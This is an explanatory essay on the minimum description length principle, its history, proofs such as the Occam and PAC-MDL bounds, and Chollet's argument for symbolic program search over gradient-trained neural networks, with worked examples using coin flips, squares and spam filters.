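# Minimum description length, generalisation and the case for symbolic learning

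## Measuring a model by how many bits it saves

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that lets someone write down the model and the data together in the fewest bits. Any regularity in the data makes a shorter description possible, so the bits a model saves measure how much regularity it has captured. Statisticians use the principle to decide how complicated a model their data can support. Machine-learning researchers use it to think about generalisation, which means how well a model predicts data it was not trained on.

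Some researchers go further and argue that machine learning should search for short symbolic programs instead of adjusting the numbers inside large neural networks. The best known is François Chollet, who began the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks in 2019. This position combines the claim that short descriptions generalise with the claim that programs and formulas are the way to find them. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can accept the first and still think neural networks are a good way to find short descriptions.

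### Probabilities as code lengths

A code is an agreement between a sender, Alice, and a receiver, Bob, that assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each message Alice might send. If the possible messages a, b and c have the strings 0, 10 and 11, Bob can read a run of these without commas, because no string is the beginning of another. Alice would like all her strings to be short, but each short string she uses restricts the others. Once 0 stands for a, for example, every other string has to begin with 1. The Kraft inequality gives the exact limit. In any code where no string is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^−L over all messages is at most 1, where L is the length of a message's string. In the example, the sum is ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1.

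Positive numbers that add up to 1 can serve as probabilities, and minimum description length depends on this link between codes and probabilities. As Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, every code corresponds to a probability distribution and every distribution to a code, in which an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. An event of probability ½ takes 1 bit, and a one-in-a-thousand event takes about 10. Code lengths can include fractions of a bit because Alice can encode a long sequence as a single message and round up once at the end. If the data come from a distribution P, the code built from P gives shorter messages on average than a code built from any other distribution.

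A model that assigns probabilities to data can also compress the data, and the better it predicts, the more it compresses. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that the code length of a set of labels is exactly the cross-entropy loss, the standard measure of error that neural networks are trained to reduce. Their baseline is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a model. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the whole set takes about 166,000 bits.

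### The two-part code

There is a catch, which is that Bob needs the model too. If Alice has fitted it to data that Bob has never seen, Bob cannot decode the message. In a two-part code Alice deals with this by sending the model first, and then whatever in the data the model fails to predict. The total length is

L(model) + L(data given model),

where L(data given model) is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the data. In its simplest form, MDL means choosing the model that makes this sum as small as possible.

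Alice wants to send Bob the results of 1,000 coin flips, of which 700 came up heads. If they treat the coin as fair, each flip takes 1 bit. If they instead assume it lands heads with probability 0.7, each head takes 0.51 bits and each tail 1.74, for a total of about 881 bits, but Alice also has to tell Bob the 0.7. The model could also be a list of all 1,000 outcomes, and Alice would then have nothing else to send.

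| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data given the model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Biased coin, bias included | 5 | 881 | 886 |
| List of all outcomes | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

(The table ignores the bit or two that Alice needs to tell Bob which kind of model is coming.)

Alice needs only about 5 bits to state the coin's bias because she can round it. Sending the exact number of heads, one of 1,001 possibilities, would take about 10 bits and give more precision than the data can use. Grünwald shows that with n flips it is enough to state the bias in steps of roughly 1/√n, which takes about ½ log₂ n bits. For 1,000 flips, that means choosing among some 32 values, and rounding to the nearest one lengthens the rest of the message by less than a bit.

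A model that simply lists the outcomes fits the data perfectly but saves no bits, because it only moves them from the description of the data to the description of the model. This is how MDL guards against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a sample along with its pattern. Grünwald illustrates this with curves. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass through any n points, but it has n coefficients to send. A straight line has only two, but it may leave large errors to correct. The shortest message usually comes from a curve between these extremes.

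Alice and Bob must fix the code before the data arrive. Otherwise Alice could wait until she had seen the flips and assign the string "1" to her particular sequence, but Bob would need to know the code, and telling him would amount to sending the sequence. With the code fixed in advance, luck rarely produces a large saving, because at most one in 2^k of all equally likely sequences can be encoded in k bits or more below the length of its plain listing. The chance of saving at least 20 bits by luck is therefore less than one in a million, and the biased coin saves 114.

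The choice also depends on how much data there is. With 10 flips and 7 heads, the same formula gives about 8.8 bits for the data and 1.7 for the bias, slightly more than the 10 bits of the fair coin, so MDL selects the fair coin. This does not imply that the coin is fair. Grünwald stresses that preferring simple models for small samples is a strategy for predicting well, and that it can be a good one even when the process behind the data is very complicated. As data accumulate, the saving grows in proportion to n, while the bits needed to encode a parameter grow only with the logarithm of n, so MDL comes to favour richer models.

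### Sending the data block by block

The two-part code works poorly for neural networks when their parameters are sent in the usual 32-bit format. A network with a million parameters then takes 32 million bits to send, about 200 times as many as listing the CIFAR-10 labels with no model at all. Better encodings of the parameters exist, and there is also a way to avoid sending them.

In a prequential code Alice and Bob begin with the same untrained model, the same training procedure and the same inputs (the photographs, say). Only Alice has the labels. She cuts them into blocks B₁, B₂, …, Bₖ and sends the first block using the untrained model. Both of them then train on that block, and because they follow the same procedure they arrive at the same model. Alice uses it to encode the second block, both retrain on the two blocks together, and so on to the end. If qₜ is the model after training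 on the first t blocks, the total is

L(prequential) = −log₂ q₀(B₁) − log₂ q₁(B₂) − … − log₂ qₖ₋₁(Bₖ).

Alice never transmits a parameter, yet at the end Bob has both the labels and the trained model. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, set this total against the code length of the same labels under the final model, the one trained on all the blocks. The difference is the regret:

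regret = L(prequential) − L(data given final model).

The regret is the number of extra bits Alice sends because she had to learn the model along the way, and it corresponds to L(model) in a two-part code. If the final network reproduces all its training labels with near certainty, the labels' code length under that network is close to zero, so the regret is almost the whole prequential length.

The coin shows how close the two codes can be. Suppose Alice and Bob predict each flip with Laplace's rule, which sets the probability of heads to the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of flips so far plus two. The first flip takes 1 bit. If it lands heads, the rule gives another head a probability of ⅔, so a second head would take 0.58 bits and a tail 1.58. After 1,000 flips with 700 heads, in any order, the total is 886.1 bits. The regret is 886.1 − 881.3, or 4.8 bits, nearly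 the same as the 5 bits for stating the bias outright. Without the added counts in Laplace's rule, two opening tails would give heads a probability of zero, and a head on the third flip would take infinitely many bits to send.

A prequential code also tests prediction, since the model must predict each block before training on it. A learner that only memorises cannot predict the next block, so it saves no bits there. Grünwald gives this as the reason the method protects against overfitting without any explicit penalty on complexity.

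### The shortest program

All these lengths depend on the family of models that Alice and Bob agreed to use. The most general family is the set of all computer programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs it. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 bits that repeats 0001. A one-line loop can print it in 43 characters, or about 340 bits at eight bits a character. For 10,000 flips of a fair coin, the shortest program will almost certainly be little more than a print statement containing the whole sequence.

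No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to find and print a string whose complexity exceeds the longer program's own length. The longer program would then be a description of the string shorter than its shortest description, which is impossible.

Any program that prints the data still gives an upper bound on the complexity, though a much shorter program may exist. The complexity also changes with the choice of programming language, but only by an amount that stays bounded however long the data are. Instead of considering all programs, practical versions of MDL therefore use narrower codes, such as those for coins or polynomials, in which people can find the shortest description.

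### Where the idea came from

The program-based version is older. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as continuing a long sequence of symbols. Solomonoff proposed giving each sequence a prior probability based on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, produce it, with shorter inputs counting for more. Solomonoff later proved that predictions made this way converge on the right ones. Andrey Kolmogorov, who was more concerned with randomness than prediction, independently arrived at the same measure of complexity in 1965, and it is now called Kolmogorov complexity.

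A practical method appeared soon afterwards in the classification of specimens. Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the shortest record of all the measurements. The record has to include a description of each class, the class of each specimen and the specimen's deviations from what is typical of its class. Wallace and Boulton counted the class descriptions because the bits needed for the specimens alone keep falling as classes are added, which would leave no way to choose the number of classes. Their program, SNOB, ran on a computer at the University of Sydney, and in first tests its groupings agreed well with conventional taxonomy.

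Jorma Rissanen named the principle in a 1978 paper that, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), also introduced the two-part code for parametric models. He drew on Kolmogorov's work, did not know Solomonoff's, and had come across Wallace's but developed the theory largely independently of it. In 1984, Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid separately introduced the prequential form. Grünwald's 2007 textbook, *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, covers most of the field's work up to then and is still a standard reference.

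### Parametric and symbolic models

A parametric model is a function of fixed form whose numbers a learner adjusts to fit the data. The biased coin has one such number, a quadratic curve three, and a large neural network billions. A symbolic model consists of discrete parts, such as the instructions of a program, the signs in a formula or the rules in a list. A small change to a parameter usually makes a small change to the predictions, so a learner can improve a parametric model in many small steps. Finding a program mostly means searching, because changing one instruction can change everything the program does. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a formula such as Newton's law for a falling body contains a constant that somebody has to measure.

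Description length applies equally to symbolic programs and parametric models, and it does not favour symbols by definition. In the earlier example of 10,000 bits that repeat 0001, a biased coin needs about 8,120 bits because it captures only that a quarter of the bits are 1s. A model that predicts each bit from the three before it needs far fewer. It has eight parameters, one probability for each combination of three bits. At about 13 bits per parameter, plus the first three bits of the sequence, the message comes to roughly 110 bits, because every later prediction is certain. That is shorter than the 340 bits of the one-line program, although a terser programming language would narrow the gap or reverse it. The program is better for the digits of π, because a short one can generate as many digits as anyone wants, while nobody has found a pattern of frequencies in them that such a parametric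 model could exploit.

The number of parameters is also an unreliable measure of complexity. Grünwald reports an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt with two formulas from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical intensity. Stevens's formula is a power law and Fechner's is a logarithm, and each has two adjustable parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula, with noise, and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens's fitted better in 67 per cent of the trials, even though Fechner's had produced the data, because the power law can match more patterns, including patterns that are only noise. More recent versions of MDL add bits for that flexibility, which a count of parameters doesn't measure.

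### New data from the same source, and from a different one

Generalisation is in-distribution when the new data come from the same source as the training data, as when Alice flips the same coin another thousand times. It is out-of-distribution when the source has changed, for example if somebody swaps the coin.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which a classifier has to sort photographs into water birds and land birds, and the water birds in the training photographs mostly appear against water. A model can do well on these and similar photographs by using the background, but it is likely to misclassify a water bird standing on land. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so once conditions change.

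A code length computed on the training photographs does not show whether a model recognises water birds by their features or by the water behind them. Water birds do tend to appear with water in those photographs, so a model that uses the background saves bits. If the background is also simpler to describe than beaks and feet, the model with the shortest description may well be the one that misclassifies a water bird standing in a field.

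## The argument for short programs over fitted curves

Minimum description length does not by definition favour programs, so the case for them needs further premises. The case is easiest to see when a task follows an exact rule. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the squares of the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and Bob already has the numbers. The largest square is 10,000, which fits in 14 bits, so a plain table takes 101 × 14 = 1,414 bits. She could instead send the program x*x, which reproduces the whole table and takes three characters, or 24 bits at eight bits a character.

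Now Bob wants the square of 1,000, which the table does not contain. He could extend a straight line through the last two points. The squares rise by 199 between 99 and 100, from 9,801 to 10,000, so 900 more such steps would give 189,100. The program gives the right answer, 1,000,000.

Other programs also fit the 101 squares. For example, `x*x if x<101 else 0` reproduces every entry and returns 0 for any larger x. But it has 19 characters, which take 152 bits, so MDL selects the shorter program.

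The straight line is a fair stand-in for many neural networks. A common building block, the rectified linear unit, outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A network of these units computes a function made of straight pieces, so beyond the last bend the function is a straight line. Its slope need not be 199, but the squares eventually outgrow any straight line.

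### What the example leaves out

The program is short mainly because Alice and Bob share a language that already has multiplication. If the language had only addition, Alice would have to send a loop that starts from zero and adds x, x times over. In Python this takes 26 characters, or 208 bits, which is still much shorter than the table of 101 squares. But a table of the squares of 0 to 9 takes only 70 bits, so Alice would do better to send that, even though Bob could not use it to work out the square of 10.

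Multiplication helps fitted curves as well as programs. Fitting a quadratic curve, a + bx + cx², to the squares gives a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, which take few bits to send, and the curve predicts as well as the program at x = 1,000. A fitted curve goes wrong here only if it comes from a family that doesn't include x².

The squares are also free of noise. If each entry carried an error with eight equally likely values, every model would need 3 more bits per entry to correct the errors, or 303 bits in all, and formulas slightly different from x*x would fit almost as well. For example, adding x³/500,000 changes each entry by at most 2, which could pass for noise, but it changes the answer at x = 1,000 by 2,000.

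### Chollet's case against curve fitting

Chollet, who also created the deep-learning library Keras, traces his doubts to 2016, when he was trying to make recurrent networks learn first-order logic. First-order logic is a formal language for statements about all or some members of a set, and recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time, carrying a memory between steps. Such networks could represent what the task required, but his did not learn it. He attributes this to gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

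In 2024 he named two remedies. A model could adapt to each new problem at test time, after its main training, as he believes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 does. Or researchers could replace gradient descent with something like MDL and discrete program search.

Chollet gives the fullest version of the argument in his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, where he writes that a parametric curve can only store information, which makes it "a kind of database". Training fills the database and then freezes it. The model can look up what it has stored and blend neighbouring entries, so it does well on inputs close to its training data and breaks down on inputs far from it. On this view, a network trained on the squares of 0 to 100 stores a smooth version of Alice's table.

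One of his examples is adding two numbers written out as digits, such as 4357 + 8936. Chollet says that a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, reaches high accuracy after training on hundreds of thousands of such sums but still makes occasional mistakes. The method children learn at school never fails, because it is a few exact steps for carrying digits. He thinks the network estimates answers from similar sums in its training data. He also says that language models at the time were about 70 per cent accurate at digit addition when they could not run code.

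Another example is sorting. With enough data, a network can learn to sort lists of five numbers, though it will still make occasional mistakes. It needs retraining on more data to sort lists of ten. A sorting program takes a few lines of Python and works on a list of any length.

Chollet thinks fitted curves are better than programs at some tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits. He says a program written without machine learning might reach 90 per cent accuracy after thousands of lines that count closed loops and find centres of mass, while a fitted network does better with far less effort. He therefore distinguishes two kinds of abstraction: grouping things by similarity, which suits perception, and finding exactly the same structure in different things, which suits reasoning. In his view, deep learning is very good at the first and has almost no ability to do the second. He adds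 that there is no sharp boundary between them, since a continuous curve with enough coefficients can embed a discrete program.

Chollet expects short descriptions to exist outside arithmetic because of what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. He thinks the world's seemingly endless variety comes from combining a fairly small number of basic patterns, much as a few glass beads make all the pictures in a kaleidoscope. A learner that had extracted the patterns could describe a new situation briefly by listing the ones it combines. Chollet thinks that deep learning extracts patterns passably but needs far too much data to do so, and that it cannot recombine them once training is over.

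Chollet's alternative is program synthesis, in which a search algorithm goes through possible programs until it finds one that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. He says a couple of examples can be enough, where a network would need a great many. The textbook presents this as a complement to deep learning, and he expects future systems to use both.

### Symbolic descent

Chollet and Mike Knoop, who had set up the ARC Prize competition together, announced a company called Ndea in January 2025 to pursue this programme. Chollet said then that it had "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Ndea's home page compares program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning around 2012, and gives the two fields equal importance. *Ndea*, a profile by the start-up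 investor Y Combinator, lists a team of 15 and a first goal of merging the two.

By March 2026 Chollet was talking about something more radical, replacing neural networks with compact symbolic programs, in Y Combinator's podcast interview *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*. In an extract that Ndea posted, he calls the work "a new branch of machine learning" and an alternative to deep learning. The method, called symbolic descent, is supposed to do for symbolic models what gradient descent does for parametric ones. Gradient descent improves a model until it fits the data, while symbolic descent aims to find the shortest symbolic model that explains them.

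According to Summify's *François Chollet*, an automated summary of the interview, Chollet expects short symbolic models to need much less training data, take less compute to run and generalise better. He justifies the approach with the MDL principle. A short model should need less data because it has few bits to determine, and better generalisation is the expected benefit of following MDL. Shortness alone doesn't guarantee less compute, though, because a program of a few lines can run for hours.

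Between January and June 2026 Ndea used its X account mainly for job adverts and interviews with program synthesis researchers, and it posted no results from symbolic descent there. The nearest thing to a published result is *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026), an April paper with one co-author from the company, Clément Bonnet. The researchers thank Chollet for early conversations that helped inspire their design.

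Their system learns its own small programming language. One network takes a few example inputs and outputs and produces a sequence of learned symbols, which a second network executes one at a time. Gradient descent cannot gradually improve an all-or-nothing choice of symbol, so the researchers replace each choice with a weighted mixture of symbols and slowly sharpen the mixture until one symbol dominates. For a new task, the system generates an initial program and refines it by gradient descent until the program matches the examples.

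Macfarlane and colleagues tested the system on sequences of 20 items. After training on left shifts of one to five places, it got 99 per cent of the answers right on shifts of six to ten. After training on shifts of seven to nine places, it got all the answers right on shifts of one to three. It also scored 91 per cent on tasks that combined two operations it had only seen separately. A network that read the examples and answered directly scored 0, 0 and 13 per cent on the same three tests, and the system did about as badly with the refinement switched off.

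The learned symbols were easy to interpret. One moved the list by one place and another by two. To move it by eight places, a shift it had never seen, the system used the first symbol four times and the second twice. When the researchers removed either the step-by-step execution or the discreteness of the symbols, accuracy on new kinds of task fell to between 1 and 5 per cent.

These results support Chollet's view that discrete, reusable parts help a model go beyond its training data. They do not support replacing gradient descent, which both trains this system and searches for its programs. They also provide little evidence about MDL. Training included a penalty on the number of different symbols in use, which resembles a penalty on description length, but removing it caused only a small drop in performance. Macfarlane and colleagues add that the language has no symbols that take a number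 as an argument (such as "add k" for any k) and no way to branch, and that the search takes a lot of computation.

### The argument in four premises

The statements so far come from different years and vary in strength, but together they amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The shortest description of the data generalises best.
2. Rules have short programs but long descriptions as parametric models.
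3. Gradient descent does not find the short solution, even when the network can express it.
4. Program search can find the short solution at a bearable cost.

The conclusion that machine learning should search for programs instead of fitting parameters depends on all four premises. If gradient descent does find short solutions, there is no reason to give it up. If program search takes too much computation, the short program is still the right target, but nobody can find it. The more modest conclusion in Chollet's textbook, that future systems should combine the two methods, requires only that networks do badly on tasks with exact rules and that program search can handle those tasks.

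Proponents usually take the claim that the shortest description generalises best from Solomonoff. For example, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to write Python programs that reproduce an agent's past behaviour, and instructs it to keep them concise. The paper justifies this on the grounds that searching for the smallest program is theoretically optimal for generalisation. Solomonoff's own method takes a weighted combination of many programs, so relying on the single shortest one needs a separate proof.

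Proofs can show what follows from given assumptions about the programming language and the source of the data. Experiments can compare models that fit the same data equally well but differ in length, such as `x*x` and `x*x if x<101 else 0`. Some of these experiments have to use data from a changed source, because proponents of short programs also promise success out of distribution. A model that recognises water birds by the water behind them can do well on data from the original source but fail when the backgrounds change.

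Researchers can test whether rules have long descriptions as parametric models by measuring both the program and the model in bits, but the result depends heavily on how they encode the parameters. Suppose a network of rectified linear units has to reproduce the 101 squares, with its outputs rounded to the nearest whole number. No straight line passes within less than half a unit of three consecutive squares, so the function needs at least 51 straight pieces. In a single-layer network, each unit adds at most one bend, so the network needs at least 50 units. At three numbers per unit and 10 bits per number, that is 1,500 bits, more than the table takes.

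This estimate is too pessimistic about networks. A deeper network can produce many more pieces with the same number of units. The single-layer network's parameters can also follow a regular pattern, with evenly spaced bends, which a clever code could compress. A convincing measurement would therefore compare the shortest known program for a task with the shortest known encoding of a network that performs it equally well, including on inputs longer than those in the training data. A compact network that adds numbers of any length would count against the premise.

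The strength of the argument also depends on how many tasks have short rules. Sorting and addition do, but recognising handwriting does not seem to. The kaleidoscope hypothesis is a guess that short descriptions are common in the wider world. Researchers can test it by looking for them in scientific measurements and other data that nobody designed to be simple.

The premise about gradient descent distinguishes what a network can represent from what it can learn. Chollet's experience in 2016 is a single case, and a failed attempt may only mean that the network was too small or the training too short. A better experiment uses a task that a network can perform exactly with parameters set by hand. The experimenter trains networks of the same design from random starting points and checks whether any of them finds that solution or another that works on every input. If the trained networks fail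 only on inputs longer than those they trained on, they have probably found an approximation. If more data or longer training leads them to the exact solution, the premise is too strong. Some researchers reply that trained networks already favour short programs.

A failure of this sort has two possible explanations. The training objective may be at fault, because standard training minimises L(data given model) and ignores L(model). Once a network fits its training data perfectly, training does little to make it simpler. If the objective is the cause, adding a penalty for model length could fix the failure without abandoning gradient descent. Alternatively, gradient descent may get stuck at a long solution even with the penalty. Experimenters can tell these apart by training networks with the penalty and checking whether the exact solution has a lower total description length than the one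 training finds.

Program search requires a lot of computation, an obstacle that Chollet himself stresses. One simple method tries programs in order of length, so the first program that fits is also the shortest. With about 100 possible characters in each position, there are a million strings of three characters, and a computer could try them all in seconds and find x*x. For the 26-character loop there are 10⁵² strings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10⁴³ seconds. The universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A search can skip the strings that are not valid programs, which is most of them, but the number of valid programs also grows very quickly with length. Chollet says this is why program synthesis could only produce very short programs when he was writing.

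His answer is to let a neural network guide the search. Programmers consider only a handful of approaches to a problem, and he thinks a network trained on millions of solved problems could similarly learn which programs are worth trying. Ndea's home page proposes the same approach, which is mixed because each program is discrete but the network that guides the search is a fitted curve.

Other proponents have tried to do without a neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a solver that uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers, to look for the programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. It scored 13.33 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger present it as a proof of concept and say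 they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

A fair comparison has to count more than the compute used in one search. If a neural network guides the search, the compute used to train it counts too, though many tasks can share that training. If people chose the language's building blocks with the test in mind, their work also counts, and the programs look shorter than they would in a general language. For example, x*x is shorter in a language with multiplication built in. The most informative measurements would show how the resources needed to find a solution grow with program length, using the same language throughout.

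## Proofs that a short description predicts well

The argument for short programs starts from the premise that the shortest description of the data generalises best. Learning theorists have proved several results close to this, and the proofs are simple. The best known comes from *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), which showed that any fast method of finding a nearly shortest rule that fits the data is also a method of learning to predict. Theorists now usually state the result as a limit on a rule's error rate, called the Occam bound.

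### The Occam bound

Suppose Alice has 10,000 emails, each labelled spam or not spam, and finds a rule that labels all of them correctly. She wants to know how often the rule will be wrong on new emails. Assume that the old and new emails are independent random draws from the same source.

If a rule was picked before anyone looked at the emails and mislabels a fraction ε of all emails from the source, it gets one random email right with probability 1 − ε. It gets m in a row right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). For a rule that is wrong 1 per cent of the time, the chance of getting 10,000 emails right is less than 10⁻⁴³.

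But Alice chose her rule because it fitted, perhaps after trying a great many, so she needs the chance that any bad rule fits. The probability that at least one of several things happens is no larger than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. By the Kraft inequality, a code has room for at most 2^L rules of L bits or fewer. So the chance that some rule of up to L bits has an error rate above ε and still fits all m examples is at most

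2^L × e^(−εm).

Alice decides what risk δ she is willing to take, sets this expression equal to δ and solves for ε:

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule of up to L bits that fits all m examples has an error rate of at most ε. Karlin (2017) gives the bound in this form in the lecture notes *CSE 522*. L doesn't have to be chosen in advance. Each rule can be allowed a risk of δ × 2^−L, where L is that rule's own length. By the Kraft inequality these risks add up to at most δ, so the bound holds for rules of all lengths at once.

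For a rule of 100 bits, 10,000 emails and a risk of 5 per cent, L ln 2 is 69.3 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the error rate is at most 72.3/10,000, or 0.72 per cent. Nearly all of this bound comes from the length of the rule. Cutting the risk from 5 per cent to one in a million raises the bound only to 0.83 per cent.

A rule that takes about 100 bits to describe can be useful. Blum (2020), in *An Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning*, gives the example of decision lists, which are chains of if-then rules that each test one feature ("if the sender is unknown, spam; otherwise, if…"). With n yes-or-no features there are at most n! × 2 × 4^n such lists. For 20 features that is about 2^102, so about 102 bits are enough to specify any of them.

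The bound grows in step with the length of the rule:

| Rule that fits all 10,000 emails | Bits | Error rate at most |
|---|---|---|
| Short rule | 100 | 0.72% |
| Longer rule | 1,000 | 7.0% |
| Rule with one bit for each label | 10,000 | 69% |
| Network with a million 32-bit weights | 32,000,000 | no limit |

A rule that takes as many bits to describe as the labels do has a guarantee worse than flipping a coin. For the network, the formula bounds the error rate at about 2,218, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1. Alice would need more than 22 million emails to bring the bound below 1, and about 2.2 billion to bring it down to 1 per cent.

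### How short a rule has to be

The bound applies to any rule that fits the examples, not just the shortest. This helps because the shortest rule is often computationally hard to find, as Kearns and Vazirani note in the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*. They only require the rule's length to grow more slowly than the number of examples. For instance, a method might produce rules 100√m bits long for m examples. With 10,000 examples, the rule is as long as the labels and the guarantee is useless. With a million examples the error bound is 6.9 per cent, and with 100 million it is 0.69 per cent.

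A table that memorises every example never passes this test, because it takes at least two bits per example, one or more for the email and one for its label. The bound therefore stays above 1 however many examples there are.

Finding a short rule that fits is easy for some kinds of rule. To build a decision list, Alice looks for a feature value that occurs only in spam, or only in legitimate emails, makes it the next rule, sets aside the emails it covers, and repeats. Blum shows that if any decision list fits the data, this procedure finds one. But decision trees can branch, and finding even roughly the smallest one that fits is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. The amount of computation that search needs, which Chollet regards as the main obstacle to program synthesis, therefore depends a great deal on the kind of rule.

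### Good rules that are long

The Occam bound is an upper limit on error, so it implies that a short rule that fits the data probably predicts well, but it doesn't rule out longer rules that also predict well.

Suppose Alice draws 101 numbers at random from 0 to 100, with repeats allowed, and checks two programs for squares on them, `x*x` and `x*x if x<101 else 0`. Neither program ever makes a mistake on numbers from this source. Each needs an extra character to mark its end, to satisfy the Kraft inequality, so they take 32 and 160 bits. If we allow a 5 per cent chance that the bound fails, it limits the short program's error rate to 25 per cent. For the long program the bound is 113 per cent, which is no limit at all, although that program is just as accurate. Blum makes the same point in his lecture and adds that the bound does not show that complicated explanations are bad.

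With 10,000 draws the bounds fall to 0.25 and 1.1 per cent, so Alice now has a good guarantee for both programs. The programs still disagree about the square of 1,000, and the bounds don't establish which is right because the source never produces 1,000. MDL prefers `x*x`, which gives the correct answer there, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that two rules can both fit the training data and have similar guarantees while disagreeing on everything else. For example, if the classifier that recognises water birds by the water behind them has a short rule, it has an excellent guarantee for new photographs from the original source but none for photographs of water birds in fields.

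Board and Pitt proved a partial converse to the Occam bound in 1990, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) strengthened it. The converse applies to classes of rules that are closed under exception lists, meaning that a rule patched with a list of exceptions is still in the class. If any method can learn such a class from random examples, then some method can learn it by producing short rules that fit those examples. That method takes a nearly correct rule and appends its few mistakes on the sample, much as in a two-part code. The result is about what some method can do for a whole class, so a particular good rule may still be long.

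As with MDL itself, Alice has to fix the code before she sees the emails, because each rule's share of the risk must be set in advance. If she gave a memorised table a one-bit name afterwards, she would get a limit of 0.04 per cent for a rule that has learned nothing.

Within that restriction she can use any code she likes. Two people with different ideas of what is simple can each apply the bound with their own language, and a broad language raises the bound only slightly more than a narrow one. Yang, Li and colleagues calculate that making the class of rules a million times larger adds about 20 bits to the description. With 10,000 examples, that raises the bound by 0.14 percentage points.

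### Rules that make some mistakes

Few real rules fit every example. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, extends the argument to those that don't. In place of the chance that a bad rule makes no mistakes, Langford uses the chance that it makes as few as Alice observed. The rest of the proof is the same, with a risk of δ × 2^−L for each rule. The result has no neat formula, but a simpler and looser version does:

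true error ≤ training error + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

For 100 bits, 10,000 emails and a 5 per cent risk, the square root is 6.0 percentage points. A rule that mislabels 1 per cent of the training emails then has a true error rate of at most 7.0 per cent. Langford's sharper calculation lowers this limit to 2.7 per cent. The square-root bound is especially loose when the rule makes no mistakes on the training emails, giving a limit of 6.0 per cent compared with 0.72 per cent from the original bound.

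One of Langford's examples is a forecaster who always predicts "no rain" and is wrong on 38 days out of 100. If those days were used only for testing, the true error rate lies between 30 and 47 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. If the forecaster also used them to choose the rule, having given it a weight of one tenth in advance (equivalent to a 3.3-bit description), the range widens to between 26 and 51 per cent, because the same data were used to choose the rule and to judge it.

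Nobody can improve this bound much without using more information. Langford proves that for any code, number of examples and number of mistakes, there is a learning problem on which the bound fails almost as often as its stated failure probability allows. One kind of extra information is how similar the rules are to each other. If all the rules in the code made identical predictions, choosing among them would add no risk of overfitting, and counting them separately would make Alice's bound looser than necessary. The bound may be too loose for neural networks for the same reason, because many different settings of the weights compute nearly the same function.

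These results limit the error of each rule separately. They do not guarantee that the rule with the shortest two-part code is the best one available. Grünwald and Langford proved in 2004 that it can be worse than the best one, even with unlimited data, as reported by Zhu and Srebro (2025) in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*.

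### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Blum and Langford (2003), in *PAC-MDL Bounds*, turned the Occam bound into a result about messages. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the risk δ and "approximately" to the error rate ε. Suppose Bob has the emails in a training set and a test set, but none of their labels. Alice sends him a string of bits from which he can work out a label for every email. The bound depends on the length of that string.

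Suppose there are 20,000 emails, and a random split puts half in the training set and half in the test set. Take one particular string and suppose that its labels are wrong on b emails in all. The string will look perfect on the training set only if all b mistakes happen to fall in the test set. The chance of that is at most (½)^b, so for ten mistakes it is less than one in a thousand. Alice again allows each string of L bits a risk of δ × 2^−L. It follows that, except with probability δ, any string that gets every training label right makes at most

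L + log₂(1/δ)

mistakes on the test set. A string of 100 bits, at a 5 per cent risk, makes at most 104 mistakes on 10,000 test emails. Each additional bit that Alice sends allows at most one more mistake.

When the string also makes mistakes on the training set, the calculation is slightly longer. Banerjee and Langford (2004), in *An Objective Evaluation Criterion for Clustering*, explain it with a bucket of balls, red for training examples and blue for test examples. The string's mistakes are like a handful of balls drawn at random. A handful with very few red balls is unlikely to have a great many blue ones.

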